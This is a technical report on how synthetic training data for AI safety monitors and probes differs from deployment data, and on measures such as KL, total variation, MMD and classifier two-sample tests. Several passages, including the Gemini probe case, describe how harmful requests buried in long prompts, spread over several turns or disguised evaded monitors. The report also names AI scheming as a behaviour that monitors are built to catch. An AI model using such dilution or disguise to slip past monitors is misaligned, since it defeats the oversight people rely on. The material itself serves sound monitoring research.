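# Measuring the gap between synthetic training data and deployment data for AI evaluators

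## Why evaluators are trained on synthetic data, and how deployment data can differ

An AI evaluator is a model that scores or labels the inputs or outputs of an AI system. Companies use evaluators to flag dangerous requests to a chatbot, grade its answers, and search the records of software agents for signs of sabotage. An evaluator that runs on live traffic is called a monitor. Developers often build evaluators from synthetic data, meaning examples that a language model wrote for the purpose, and then run them on deployment data, meaning examples from actual use. The two can differ in length, style, language, subject, and share of harmful material. Statisticians call such a difference between two data distributions a distribution shift. A monitor with an excellent record on synthetic conversations may therefore do much worse on real ones.

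The running example in this report is a company that trains a monitor on synthetic conversations, half of them harmful, and then deploys it on a chat service where about 1% of conversations are harmful. P is the distribution of the synthetic data, and Q is the distribution of the deployment data.

### Three kinds of evaluator

Activation probes are the kind of evaluator that needs the least computation. When a language model processes a text, it computes many numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier, sometimes just a weighted sum, that turns those numbers into a score. Because the monitored model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation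 than monitors that are medium-sized language models. Synthetic data serve as the training set, which determines the probe's weights.

To make a fine-tuned safety classifier, developers replace a language model's last layer with one that outputs a class, then train the whole model on labelled examples. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple generated such examples from seeds that human experts had written. A language model produced variations on each concept in a list of risks, templates turned the variations into requests a user might plausibly make, and a final step altered their style and tone. Ilin and colleagues warn that synthetic data may lack the complexity and noise of real data.

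A prompted judge is an off-the-shelf language model with written instructions to rate what it reads. Its weights never change, but synthetic data can be used to choose its instructions. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, tried 15 prompts on each of three language models, scored every combination on 1,000 synthetic transcripts from each of two generators, and kept the best.

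Synthetic data can also affect the alarm threshold of any evaluator that returns a score. Developers use data to choose the score above which the evaluator raises an alarm. If those data are synthetic, the threshold suits the synthetic distribution P. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless synthetic conversations might flag 5% of harmless real ones, or none.

### Why real examples are scarce

Checkervarty (2026) writes in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that monitoring probes are almost always trained on synthetic data, because labelled conversations are hardest to find for the concepts one most wants to monitor. In the running example, 1% of conversations are harmful, so a company that wants 500 real harmful ones has to label about 50,000. Some behaviours are far rarer. Storf and colleagues wanted examples of scheming, in which an AI agent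 covertly pursues its own goals, but current models so rarely scheme unprompted that there are hardly any to collect. A service that has not launched has no traffic, and after launch, privacy rules may keep the traffic out of the training set. Ilin and colleagues give privacy as one of their reasons for generating their own data.

### How a language model writes a training set

McKenzie and colleagues wanted a probe for "high-stakes" interactions, which they defined as contexts where a language model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences, such as medical or investment advice. They first asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for examples directly. The results relied too heavily on particular words, and a probe could have learned the vocabulary instead of the concept. To avoid this, the team split the generation of examples into steps.

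1. GPT-4o wrote situations in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. Each prompt fixed a domain, a type of user and a reason why the stakes might be high. For "environment", "teachers and students" and "permanent harm", the model wrote about a class that discovers a chemical plant's illegal discharges, and paired it with a class that runs a composting project. The prompt asked for similar lengths, so that length would not give the answer away.
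2. GPT-4o turned each situation into samples: questions, prompts to a chatbot, remarks in the third person. These came in four languages, four tones and four lengths, from about 20 words to about 200.
3. GPT-4o rated each sample from 1 to 10 for its stakes, and again for its own confidence. The team discarded samples with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. With the help of a simple word-count classifier, it also discarded samples that words like "minor" or "trivial" dominated.

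Around 8,000 samples remained. Checkervarty's recipe is shorter. It consists of a one-line task, a paragraph that defines the class, one hand-written example, and a request for a batch of new and varied conversations, repeated until each class has 300.

Each of these steps affects P. The classes are balanced, unlike those in real traffic, and the filter removes ambiguous conversations, which are common in real use. McKenzie and colleagues also filtered and balanced their test conversations in the same way, so their results describe the probe's performance on clear cases, while a deployed monitor also has to score ambiguous ones.

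### Scoring an evaluator

Developers test an evaluator on a held-out set of labelled examples that were not used to train it. The true positive rate is the share of harmful examples that the evaluator flags, and the false negative rate is the share that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags. Raising the score threshold for flagging lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful example gets a higher score than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

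A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many positive cases when the false positive rate must be low. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC of 0.916 over six sets of test conversations, but at a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases.

Suppose the monitor in the running example has those same rates. Out of 10,000 synthetic conversations, half of them harmful, it raises 2,150 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 98% of its alarms are right. Out of 10,000 real conversations, 100 of them harmful, it raises 43 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only 30% are right, even though neither rate has changed. Storf and colleagues also balanced their transcripts half and half, and for this reason they treat the false positive rate as what decides whether a monitor for a rare behaviour is useful.

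### The ways in which Q can differ from P

Let x be a conversation and y its correct label. The synthetic data have a joint distribution over both, which factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

In the first version, P(x) describes which conversations occur, and P(y|x) is how likely each is to be harmful. In the second, P(y) is the share of each class, and P(x|y) describes the conversations within each class. Q factors in the same way. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution. The standard types of shift differ in which factor stays the same, and *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives the two best-studied types in this notation.

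Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so P(x) ≠ Q(x), but the labelling of a given input stays the same, so P(y|x) = Q(y|x). In the running example, the generator's simulated users write tidy paragraphs, while real users make typos, break off mid-sentence and paste in error messages. A request for help with poisoning somebody is labelled harmful in either style.

Under label shift, the share of each class changes but the distribution of examples within each class stays the same, so P(y) ≠ Q(y) but P(x|y) = Q(x|y). The fall from 50% harmful to 1% is a label shift if harmful and harmless conversations each look the same in training and deployment. True and false positive rates and AUROC then do not change, because they depend only on how the evaluator scores examples within each class. The share of alarms that are correct falls sharply, as in the example above.

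*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that P(y|x) can change under label shift. By Bayes' rule, reducing the share of harmful conversations from 50% to 1% multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by 1/99. A borderline conversation with a 90% chance of being harmful under P (odds of 9 to 1) has a chance of about 8% under Q. But if the text always determines the label, the probability is 0 or 1 under both P and Q, and the same change meets the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes this overlap by reserving "covariate shift" for cases in which P(x|y) also changes.

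The distinction between label shift and covariate shift matters because telling them apart requires labels, which deployment data usually lack. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate the two. As a toy example, suppose that 80% of harmful synthetic conversations mention a weapon and 20% of harmless ones do. With balanced classes, a conversation that mentions a weapon has a 0.8 probability of being harmful, and one that doesn't has a 0.2 probability. Suppose also that 20.6% of real conversations mention a weapon.

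- If the shift is a label shift, the harmful share h solves 0.8h + 0.2(1 − h) = 0.206, and h is 1%.
- If it is a covariate shift, the old probabilities still hold, and the harmful share is 0.206 × 0.8 + 0.794 × 0.2, or about 32%.

The same observation fits a service with few problems and one with serious problems equally well. We can tell which it is only with labels or an assumption about which factor stayed fixed.

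Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, so that the same conversation deserves a different label. For example, the generator might be instructed to treat any question about a lethal dose as harmful, and the company might then sell the service to hospitals, where nurses routinely need to ask such questions. *Shift Happens* describes this type as hard to adapt to because the relation has changed in an unknown way. It is also easy to overlook. GPT-4o labelled both the synthetic samples and the test conversations of McKenzie and colleagues, so any difference between its labels for high stakes and a human's would affect both sets and not show up as an error. The team checked for this by labelling subsets by hand and found high agreement, though it judged the labels of one test set to be fuzzy.

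Missing support means that Q contains inputs the generator never produces, so Q(x) > 0 where P(x) = 0 or is so close to 0 that no example appears. For example, the samples of McKenzie and colleagues are in English, French, German and Hindi. A monitor trained on them gets no Portuguese examples, so we cannot be sure from its training how it will score Portuguese inputs. Language models also refuse to write some harmful content, a problem that Ilin and colleagues had to work around, so the synthetic data may lack the worst conversations that occur on a real service.

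How much a missing kind of conversation in the training data lowers a probe's performance depends on the concept the probe detects. Checkervarty sorted generated conversations into kinds, removed one kind at a time from the training set, and tested the probe on real data of the missing kind. For high-stakes probes, training on the remaining kinds gave 95% of the improvement in AUROC that the full set gave. For probes that check whether a reply follows the user's instruction, it gave about two thirds. Even when the prompt names a kind, the generator may not capture it. As training samples were added, probes trained on real conversations of the right kind levelled off at an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, while probes trained on generated conversations of that kind levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96.

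### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

The best-documented failure of this sort in a commercial system comes from Google DeepMind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained them on 3,175 examples, in which the attack prompts were shorter than 10,000 tokens. In production, Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. The team deliberately left long prompts out of training because they are expensive and demanding on hardware, and it also set the alarm thresholds on data without long prompts.

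Researchers hid harmful requests among the contents of several code repositories. The surrounding code doesn't change the correct label, so this is covariate shift, with missing support because the training data contains no inputs like these. A probe that averages a linear score over all tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. An attention probe, which takes a weighted average with learned weights, missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones.

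For the plain average, the mechanism is simple to work out. Let the 100 tokens of a harmful request each score a, and all other tokens b. The average over n tokens is b + (100/n)(a − b). In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the request pulls the average a tenth of the way from b to a. In one of 900,000 tokens it pulls it a nine-thousandth of the way, and no threshold set on short prompts will notice. A weighted average can suffer from the same dilution. (The paper's text faults the attention probe for the reverse, too many alarms on long prompts, but its results give that probe no false alarms at all on long harmless prompts.)

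Kramár and colleagues responded by changing the probe to compute averages within a sliding window of ten tokens and keep the highest, so the prompt's length no longer enters the calculation. The version they selected missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts. Taking the maximum can still cause false alarms, because a longer prompt has more stretches that might score high by accident. One variant missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. The team also built a cascade, which passes a prompt to a language model only when the probe is unsure. With about 8% of prompts passed on, the cascade had a lower error than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. They also trained an attention probe on long prompts, which missed 1.34% of long attacks but cost 22 times as much to train.

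This case only partly compares synthetic data with real data, because security experts curated the short attacks and the team constructed the long prompts rather than taking them from live traffic. It still shows that a gap in length alone was enough to ruin detectors that worked well on the data at hand. Other gaps remained after the team fixed this one. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that a language model had disguised.

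### Three questions that need separate answers

Someone worried about the gap between P and Q may want to know whether the two differ at all, by how much, or whether the evaluator makes more mistakes on Q. People often treat these questions as one, but an answer to one can mislead them about the others.

A two-sample test checks whether P and Q differ. It starts from the null hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution, and calculates how often chance alone would make them look at least as different as they do. If that probability is below a significance level fixed beforehand (commonly 5%), the test rejects the null hypothesis, which counts as detecting a difference. Detecting a difference where none exists is a false positive, and the significance level limits how often that happens. Missing a real difference is a false negative. Power is the probability of detecting a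 real difference of a stated size. The same terms describe an evaluator's errors, where a false positive is instead a harmless conversation that a monitor flags. Later sections focus on the classifier two-sample test, which trains a second classifier to tell synthetic examples from real ones and checks whether it beats guessing on a held-out set.

Measuring how much synthetic and deployment data differ requires a distance between their distributions, because a statistical test only indicates whether it detected a difference. With enough examples, a powerful test will detect a difference too small to matter, and with few examples it may miss a large one.

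The distance between synthetic and real data does not determine how many errors the evaluator makes. If every real conversation has a timestamp and no synthetic one does, the two sets are perfectly separable, but the difference does not affect a monitor that ignores timestamps. Now suppose the two distributions are identical except that one real conversation in 200 is an attack of a kind the generator never wrote, and the monitor misses all of these attacks. The distributions hardly differ, but if 1% of real conversations are harmful, the monitor misses half of the harmful ones.

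Measuring errors on Q directly requires labelling examples from Q. McKenzie and colleagues did this, then trained their probe further on the deployment samples and used the improvement to gauge how much performance it had lost by learning from synthetic data alone. As few as 32 samples helped, but half of them were high-stakes. On a service where 1% of conversations are harmful, finding 16 harmful ones by random sampling means labelling about 1,600 conversations.

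## Measures of the distance between two datasets

A distance between datasets is a rule for computing one number from a set of synthetic examples and a set of deployment examples. The common measures compare only the inputs, so they can be used on unlabelled traffic, but pure concept shift does not affect them. If real users sent exactly the conversations that the generator wrote, and half of those conversations now deserved a different label, every measure below would show no difference.

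### Length and perplexity

The simplest comparison is of length in tokens. Comparing whole histograms is better than comparing averages, because a dataset that mixes 10-token and 190-token conversations can have the same average as one in which every conversation has 100 tokens. Length doesn't measure content, but a gap in length alone was enough to make the Gemini probes fail.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is for some language model R. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a text of n tokens is

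PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log R(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities R assigned to the actual tokens is 1/10. To compare two datasets, we compute the average perplexity of each. Perplexity has no unit, and values are comparable only when they come from the same R.

Two datasets about entirely different subjects can have the same perplexity if they are equally predictable. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) point out in *MAUVE* that a single average also cannot separate two faults of a text generator: writing things that no real user would, and failing to write things that real users do. If the first fault raises the average and the second lowers it, the two can cancel.

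### KL divergence between word counts

Word counts keep some of the content. Let P(w) and Q(w) be the share of word w among all the words of the synthetic and the deployment data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ_w Q(w) · log( Q(w) / P(w) )

To calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, we take each word occurrence in the deployment data, divide the word's share of that data by its share of the synthetic data, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it has base 2. It ranges from 0, when the word shares are identical, to infinity. If "error" makes up 1% of the deployment data and 0.1% of the synthetic data, it contributes 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.023 nats.

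KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(Q‖P) grows when real users write words that the generator rarely wrote, while KL(P‖Q) grows when the generator wrote words that real users rarely write. A high KL(Q‖P) is more worrying for an evaluator trained on P.

KL(Q‖P) is infinite if even one word occurs in Q but never in P, which is why Pillutla and colleagues reject plain KL as a measure for generated text. The usual fix is to keep only the most frequent words or to give every word a small artificial share. With the second fix, the result depends on the share chosen. A word that makes up 1% of real text contributes 0.09 nats if its synthetic share is set to one in a million, and 0.16 nats if it is set to one in a billion.

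Word counts also discard word order. "Do not give him the pills, call a doctor" and "Do not call a doctor, give him the pills" contain the same words, so if one replaces the other throughout a dataset, the KL between the original and edited versions is zero.

### Total variation and the best possible domain classifier

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of conversations A:

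TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ · Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Total variation distance (TV) is a probability, from 0 to 1. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, describe it as the fraction of probability mass one would have to change in P to see no difference from Q. In the running example, let A be the set of harmful conversations, which has probability 0.50 under P and 0.01 under Q. If the text always determines the label and only the class shares have changed, no other set has a larger difference in probability, so TV is 0.49.

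TV does not depend on how similar two examples are. It reaches its maximum of 1 if every real conversation has a timestamp and no synthetic one does, and also if one dataset is entirely in English and the other entirely in Portuguese. We also cannot compute TV by plugging observed frequencies into the formula. Long conversations almost never repeat word for word, so the formula would give about 1 for any two samples, even two samples of the same traffic.

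A domain classifier, which predicts whether an example is synthetic or real, offers a way round this. Suppose it sees equal numbers of both, and let A now be the set of conversations that it labels "real". It is right about a real conversation with probability Q(A) and about a synthetic one with probability 1 − P(A), so

accuracy = ½ · Q(A) + ½ · (1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½ · (Q(A) − P(A))

Classifiers differ only in their choice of A, and the largest possible value of Q(A) − P(A) is TV. (The absolute value in the definition makes no difference, because swapping A for its complement reverses the sign.) Therefore

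best possible accuracy = ½ + TV/2

The best classifier labels a conversation "real" whenever Q(x) > P(x). In the running example, it would label every harmless conversation "real" and every harmful one "synthetic", and would be right 74.5% of the time.

A trained classifier rarely finds the best set. If its true accuracy is a, the formula gives only TV ≥ 2a − 1, or TV ≥ 2ε with the effect size ε = a − ½. An accuracy of 0.6 therefore means that TV is at least 0.2. Low accuracy doesn't put an upper bound on TV, because an accuracy of 0.5 is compatible with any TV, including 1. For example, a classifier that uses only length will guess at random between an English and a Portuguese dataset with the same lengths.

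The true accuracy a refers to the whole distributions, whereas held-out accuracy is an estimate from a finite sample. Michel and Näf allow for this by subtracting a margin. If the classifier is right on a fraction a_P of m held-out synthetic examples and a fraction a_Q of n real ones, their lower bound at the 5% level is

a_P + a_Q − 1 − 1.645 · √( a_P(1 − a_P)/m + a_Q(1 − a_Q)/n )

For large samples, this lower bound exceeds the true total variation distance at most about 5% of the time. The two samples can differ in size. With an accuracy of 0.56 on 1,000 examples of each kind, the raw estimate is 0.12 and the lower bound is 0.08.

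Michel and Näf also show how loose the bound can be. They drew 10,000 points from a 12-dimensional normal distribution and 10,000 from the same distribution with a 1% admixture centred elsewhere, for a TV of just under 0.01. They trained a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) on separate data. When it predicted the more probable source for each point, as is usual, it was right on 9,971 of the 20,000 points, slightly worse than guessing. When they required a probability above 0.7 before assigning a point to the contaminated sample, the same forest assigned 75 points from that sample and 13 from the other. That gives a raw estimate of 0.0062, much closer to the true TV. A cutoff of one half is best for a perfect classifier, but it can miss differences that an imperfect one has learned to detect. Choosing the cutoff after looking at the results would break the 5% guarantee,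 so they provide a second bound that allows for the search.

AUROC avoids choosing a cutoff. For a domain classifier, it is the probability that a random real example scores above a random synthetic one. At any threshold, the share of real examples above it exceeds the share of synthetic ones by at most TV. This limits the area under the curve:

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, and so TV ≥ 1 − √( 2 · (1 − AUROC) )

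A true AUROC of 0.9 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.55. If two datasets are identical except for a 1% admixture in one of them, no classifier can achieve a true AUROC above 0.51. Accuracy and AUROC both reach 1 when a single feature perfectly separates the datasets, so a missing timestamp can produce the same score as an entirely different population of users.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

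Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does take similarity into account. It usually operates on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. A function called a kernel then scores the similarity of two embeddings. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / 2σ² )

It equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that the width σ sets. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that

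MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The formula adds the average similarity within each dataset and subtracts twice the average similarity across them. If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel. MMD has no unit, and with a Gaussian kernel MMD² lies between 0 and 2. To estimate it, we average over all pairs of examples, leaving out each example's similarity to itself. The estimate can come out slightly negative.

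With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical. Some other kernels lack this property. For example, a polynomial kernel of degree two gives zero for any two distributions with the same mean and covariance.

On finite samples, MMD depends heavily on the width σ. Suppose all synthetic conversations lie at one point and all real ones at another, a distance d away. Then MMD² = 2 − 2·exp(−d²/2σ²), which is 0.79 when d equals σ and only 0.01 when d is a tenth of σ. The estimate also goes to zero when σ is very small, because each example then counts as similar only to itself. MMD values computed with different widths are therefore not comparable. Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between examples, which they call a heuristic.

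When a new kind of conversation appears in deployment, MMD² scales with the square of its share of the data. If 99% of real conversations follow P and 1% are of the new kind, the MMD² between P and the real conversations is 0.01² times the MMD² between P and the new kind, so at most 0.0002. TV in the same case can be 0.01. Anyone who reads MMD² as a percentage will dismiss such a shift.

MMD works well with many dimensions and few examples. Gretton and colleagues compared gene activity in healthy and tumour tissue, using 25 examples of each tissue type and 12,600 measurements per example. A test based on MMD detected the difference in 99% of repetitions, while a standard test for a difference in means never did. MMD also helps to locate a difference. For any text, we can compute its average similarity to the synthetic data minus its average similarity to the real data. The real conversations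 with the most negative values are the ones to read first, because the synthetic data contain relatively few texts like them.

### Fréchet distance and MAUVE

The Fréchet distance summarises each set of embeddings by its mean m and its covariance matrix C, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Its square is

d² = ‖m_P − m_Q‖² + Tr( C_P + C_Q − 2(C_P C_Q)^½ )

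where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single coordinate, this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced this comparison for generated images. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) applied it to sentence embeddings, and *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) to those of BERT, a language model from Google. Some papers report d² and others d, so the unit is either the square of the embedding's own unit or the unit itself.

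The formula gives the exact distance between two normal distributions, but it doesn't measure differences beyond mean and covariance. Suppose one coordinate measures politeness, and half the synthetic users are at +1 and half at −1, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. If real users follow a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, the Fréchet distance is zero, even though every synthetic user is at +1 or −1 and most real users are in between.

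*Fréchet Distance for Offline Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems with Sparse Labels* (2024) warns that the distance has no upper limit and that its range depends on the dataset and the number of examples. A value of 12 therefore means little without a reference value from the same set-up. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) found that the distance can be sensitive to sentence length, and compared only models whose sentence lengths matched the data.

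MAUVE, the measure that Pillutla and colleagues propose, keeps more of the shape. They embed every text with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, sort the embeddings of both datasets together into k clusters, and count how much of each dataset falls into each cluster. Two distributions over an endless variety of texts thus become two histograms with k bars. They then compare each histogram with a mixture of the two, R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q. Any cluster that occurs in P or Q also occurs in the mixture, so KL(P‖R_λ) and KL(Q‖R_λ) stay finite even when the generator never produces a whole kind of conversation. As λ runs from 0 to 1, the points

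( exp(−c · KL(Q‖R_λ)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R_λ)) )

trace a curve, where c is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under it. It has no unit, it lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means that the histograms match. One coordinate falls when real text is missing from the synthetic data, and the other when synthetic text resembles nothing real, so the two faults no longer cancel. In experiments with 5,000 generated texts per set-up, MAUVE agreed with human judgements better than earlier measures did. Its blind spot is the inside of a cluster. If questions about treating a poisoning and questions about causing one land in the same cluster, their proportions can change without changing the score.

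### High-stakes probes on six outside datasets

McKenzie and colleagues measured how far their synthetic training data was from six outside datasets and how much worse their probes performed on those datasets. The probes were trained on text from GPT-4o and use activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They compared each outside dataset with the synthetic data by length, perplexity under the same Llama model, and KL(Q‖P) over the 5,000 most frequent tokens.

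| Dataset | Contents | Mean length (tokens) | Word-count KL | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out synthetic | GPT-4o samples | 98.7 | 0.02 | 10.43 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 22.8 | 0.82 | 14.98 |
| MT Samples | Doctors' reports | 784.5 | 1.76 | 8.25 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chats with harmful requests | 275.7 | 1.77 | 6.28 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 169.7 | 1.81 | 13.17 |
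| ToolACE | Chats in which a model uses software tools | 804.1 | 2.11 | 7.05 |
| MTS Dialog | Doctor–patient conversations | 327.9 | 2.50 | 6.03 |

By word counts, even the nearest outside dataset is about 40 times as far from the training data as held-out synthetic text is. The probes' mean AUROC fell from above 0.99 on synthetic test data to about 0.916 on the outside datasets, which means the share of high-stakes and low-stakes pairs they ranked the wrong way round rose from under 1% to about 8%. This loss is modest for so large a change in vocabulary.

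The distances did not order the datasets by how well the probes performed. Aya Redteaming has the lowest KL of the six, 0.82, and Anthropic HH-RLHF has more than twice that, 1.77. Yet the probes' AUROC was 0.90 on Aya and 0.95 on Anthropic, so they misranked pairs twice as often on the closer dataset. Perplexity orders these two correctly, since Aya's is the furthest from the synthetic value, but it fails on Mental Health. That dataset has the second-closest perplexity and the closest average length, yet the probes did worse on it than almost all of the language-model monitors in the comparison, and McKenzie and colleagues do not know why. Six datasets would in any case be too few to establish a correlation.

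Part of the KL comes from the mix of languages. About 61% of the synthetic samples (4,862 of 8,000) are in English, whereas HH-RLHF is entirely in English. If the languages shared no tokens and English made up 61% of the synthetic tokens, a purely English dataset with the same English token distribution as the synthetic data would have a KL of −ln 0.61, or about 0.5 nats. This part of the distance probably does little harm to the probes' accuracy, because training on one language and testing on another within the synthetic data had no significant effect on it.

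Another reason is the labels, which none of the distances use. The researchers labelled 20 samples from each dataset by hand, with two people labelling each sample. These annotators agreed with GPT-4o's label 89% of the time on HH-RLHF and 75% of the time on Aya, where many prompts depend on cultural knowledge. They agreed with each other 80% of the time on HH-RLHF and 58% on Aya. The samples are small, but some of Aya's lower AUROC may come from disputable labels rather than unfamiliar text. In ToolACE, the stakes can depend on where the system runs. A request for a stock price is routine in most places but high-stakes at a firm that trades on the answer. The probes missed many such cases.

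The comparison is also not purely between synthetic and real text, since ToolACE, which has the second-highest KL, is itself synthetic. Differences in subject and format account for much of the measured distance.

For the four outside datasets with spare examples, the team trained the probes further on up to 256 of those examples and repeated the experiment five times. With this training, the probes beat Llama-3.3-70B with a written prompt, the strongest monitor in the comparison. The synthetic data were far from the deployment data by every measure, but probes trained first on the synthetic data did better than probes trained on the deployment examples alone. This advantage shrank as the number of deployment examples grew but remained at 256.

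### Why the choice of representation matters most

Each of these measures first converts conversations into a representation, such as a length, a list of word counts, an embedding or a score. Michel and Näf state that converting examples into another form can lower TV but never raise it. Any set of embeddings corresponds to a set of conversations, so TV on the original conversations already includes any difference in how often conversations from the two datasets fall in that set. Different conversations can have the same embedding, so two datasets may still differ when the distance between them in one representation is zero.

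*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) tested how much the choice of embedding model matters compared with the choice of distance formula. The paper ranked text generators with four distances (MAUVE, Fréchet, MMD and energy distance, which uses average Euclidean distances between examples) in the embeddings of five models. With the same embedding model, the four distances ranked the generators almost identically, with a mean rank correlation of 0.97. Changing the embedding model moved several generators substantially up or down the ranking.

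Earlier results suggest that the choice of embedding model matters less. *Training language GANs from Scratch* cites a finding that the Fréchet distance is not sensitive to it, and Pillutla and colleagues report that MAUVE can be highly robust to it. The older and newer findings may be compatible, if any reasonable embedding separates a bad generator from a good one and the choice matters only when generators are close in quality. But the newer experiment varied both the formula and the embedding, so it is the better guide to which matters more.

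Seemingly minor settings, such as the maximum input length, are also part of the representation. The embedding models in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* process at most 512 tokens. The average text in MT Samples and ToolACE is longer than that, and text past the limit would not affect any of the four distances. The same limit would cut off a harmful request deep inside a long prompt, the kind of prompt on which the Gemini probes failed.

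The most relevant representation is often the one the evaluator uses. McKenzie and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word statistics from the same synthetic data, and it did far worse than the probe on the outside datasets. A large shift in vocabulary can directly harm a classifier that uses only vocabulary. A probe uses activations, which may change much less when users express the same idea in other words, so it makes sense to compute MMD or train the domain classifier on those activations.

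One can also compare only the evaluator's final scores. A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the shares of the two datasets that score below any given threshold. It ranges from 0 to 1, is a lower bound on TV, and needs no embedding. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) uses it alongside MMD on the classifier's embeddings, and notes that MMD is sensitive to shifts that move the embeddings but leave the distribution of scores unchanged. Such shifts can be dangerous for a monitor, because a new kind of attack may receive the same low scores as harmless conversations. The change in traffic is then detectable only in a representation with more detail than the score.

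## How a classifier two-sample test works

The accuracy of a domain classifier gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between synthetic and real conversations. A classifier two-sample test (C2ST) uses the same accuracy to decide whether the two samples come from different distributions. If the distributions are identical, no classifier can identify the origin of unseen examples better than chance, so an accuracy well above one half is evidence of a difference. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out the procedure, studies its properties, and traces the idea to Jerome Friedman's *On multivariate goodness of fit and two sample testing* (2003).

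### The procedure

The test starts with equal numbers of synthetic and real examples.

1. Label every synthetic example 0 and every real example 1. These labels record only the origin of a conversation, so harmful and harmless synthetic conversations both get a 0.
2. Shuffle all the examples and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to estimate, for any example z, the probability f(z) that z is real.
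4. On the held-out set, predict "real" whenever f(z) is above ½, and compute the share of correct predictions.
5. Compute the p-value, which is the probability of an accuracy at least this high if P = Q. Reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below the significance level.

The test works with any classifier. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a neural network with one layer of 20 hidden units and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an example by a vote among the most similar training examples. We can try many classifiers and settings and keep the best, as long as we use only the training set to choose. If we used the held-out set, the reported accuracy would be the highest of several attempts, partly by luck.

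### The null distribution

Suppose that P = Q, and take any held-out conversation. Its text carries no information about its origin, so whichever label the classifier predicts, the prediction is right with probability ½. If the n held-out conversations are independent, the number of correct predictions K has the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. This is the binomial distribution with probability ½, and the p-value for k correct predictions is

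P(K ≥ k) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ C(n, j), summed over j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. K has mean n/2 and variance n/4. The accuracy is K/n, so it has mean ½ and variance (n/4)/n² = 1/(4n), and for large n it is approximately normal. With 1,000 held-out examples, its standard deviation is 0.0158, and a test at the 5% level rejects when the accuracy exceeds ½ + 1.645 × 0.0158, or 0.526. (If the held-out set contains exactly as many real as synthetic examples, the true variance is at most 1/(4n), so the formula errs on the side of caution.)

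A poor classifier lowers the power of the test but leaves the false positive rate at the chosen level. Lopez-Paz and Oquab checked this by drawing both samples from the same normal distribution, repeating the test 100 times at each of several sample sizes from 25 to 10,000. Apart from random variation, the test rejected no more than the intended 5% of the time.

### Permutation p-values

The binomial formula applies to the accuracy of a fixed classifier on balanced, independent examples. In other cases we can use a permutation test. We reassign the origin labels among the examples at random, recompute the score, and repeat this B times. The p-value is

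p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the true labels) / (B + 1)

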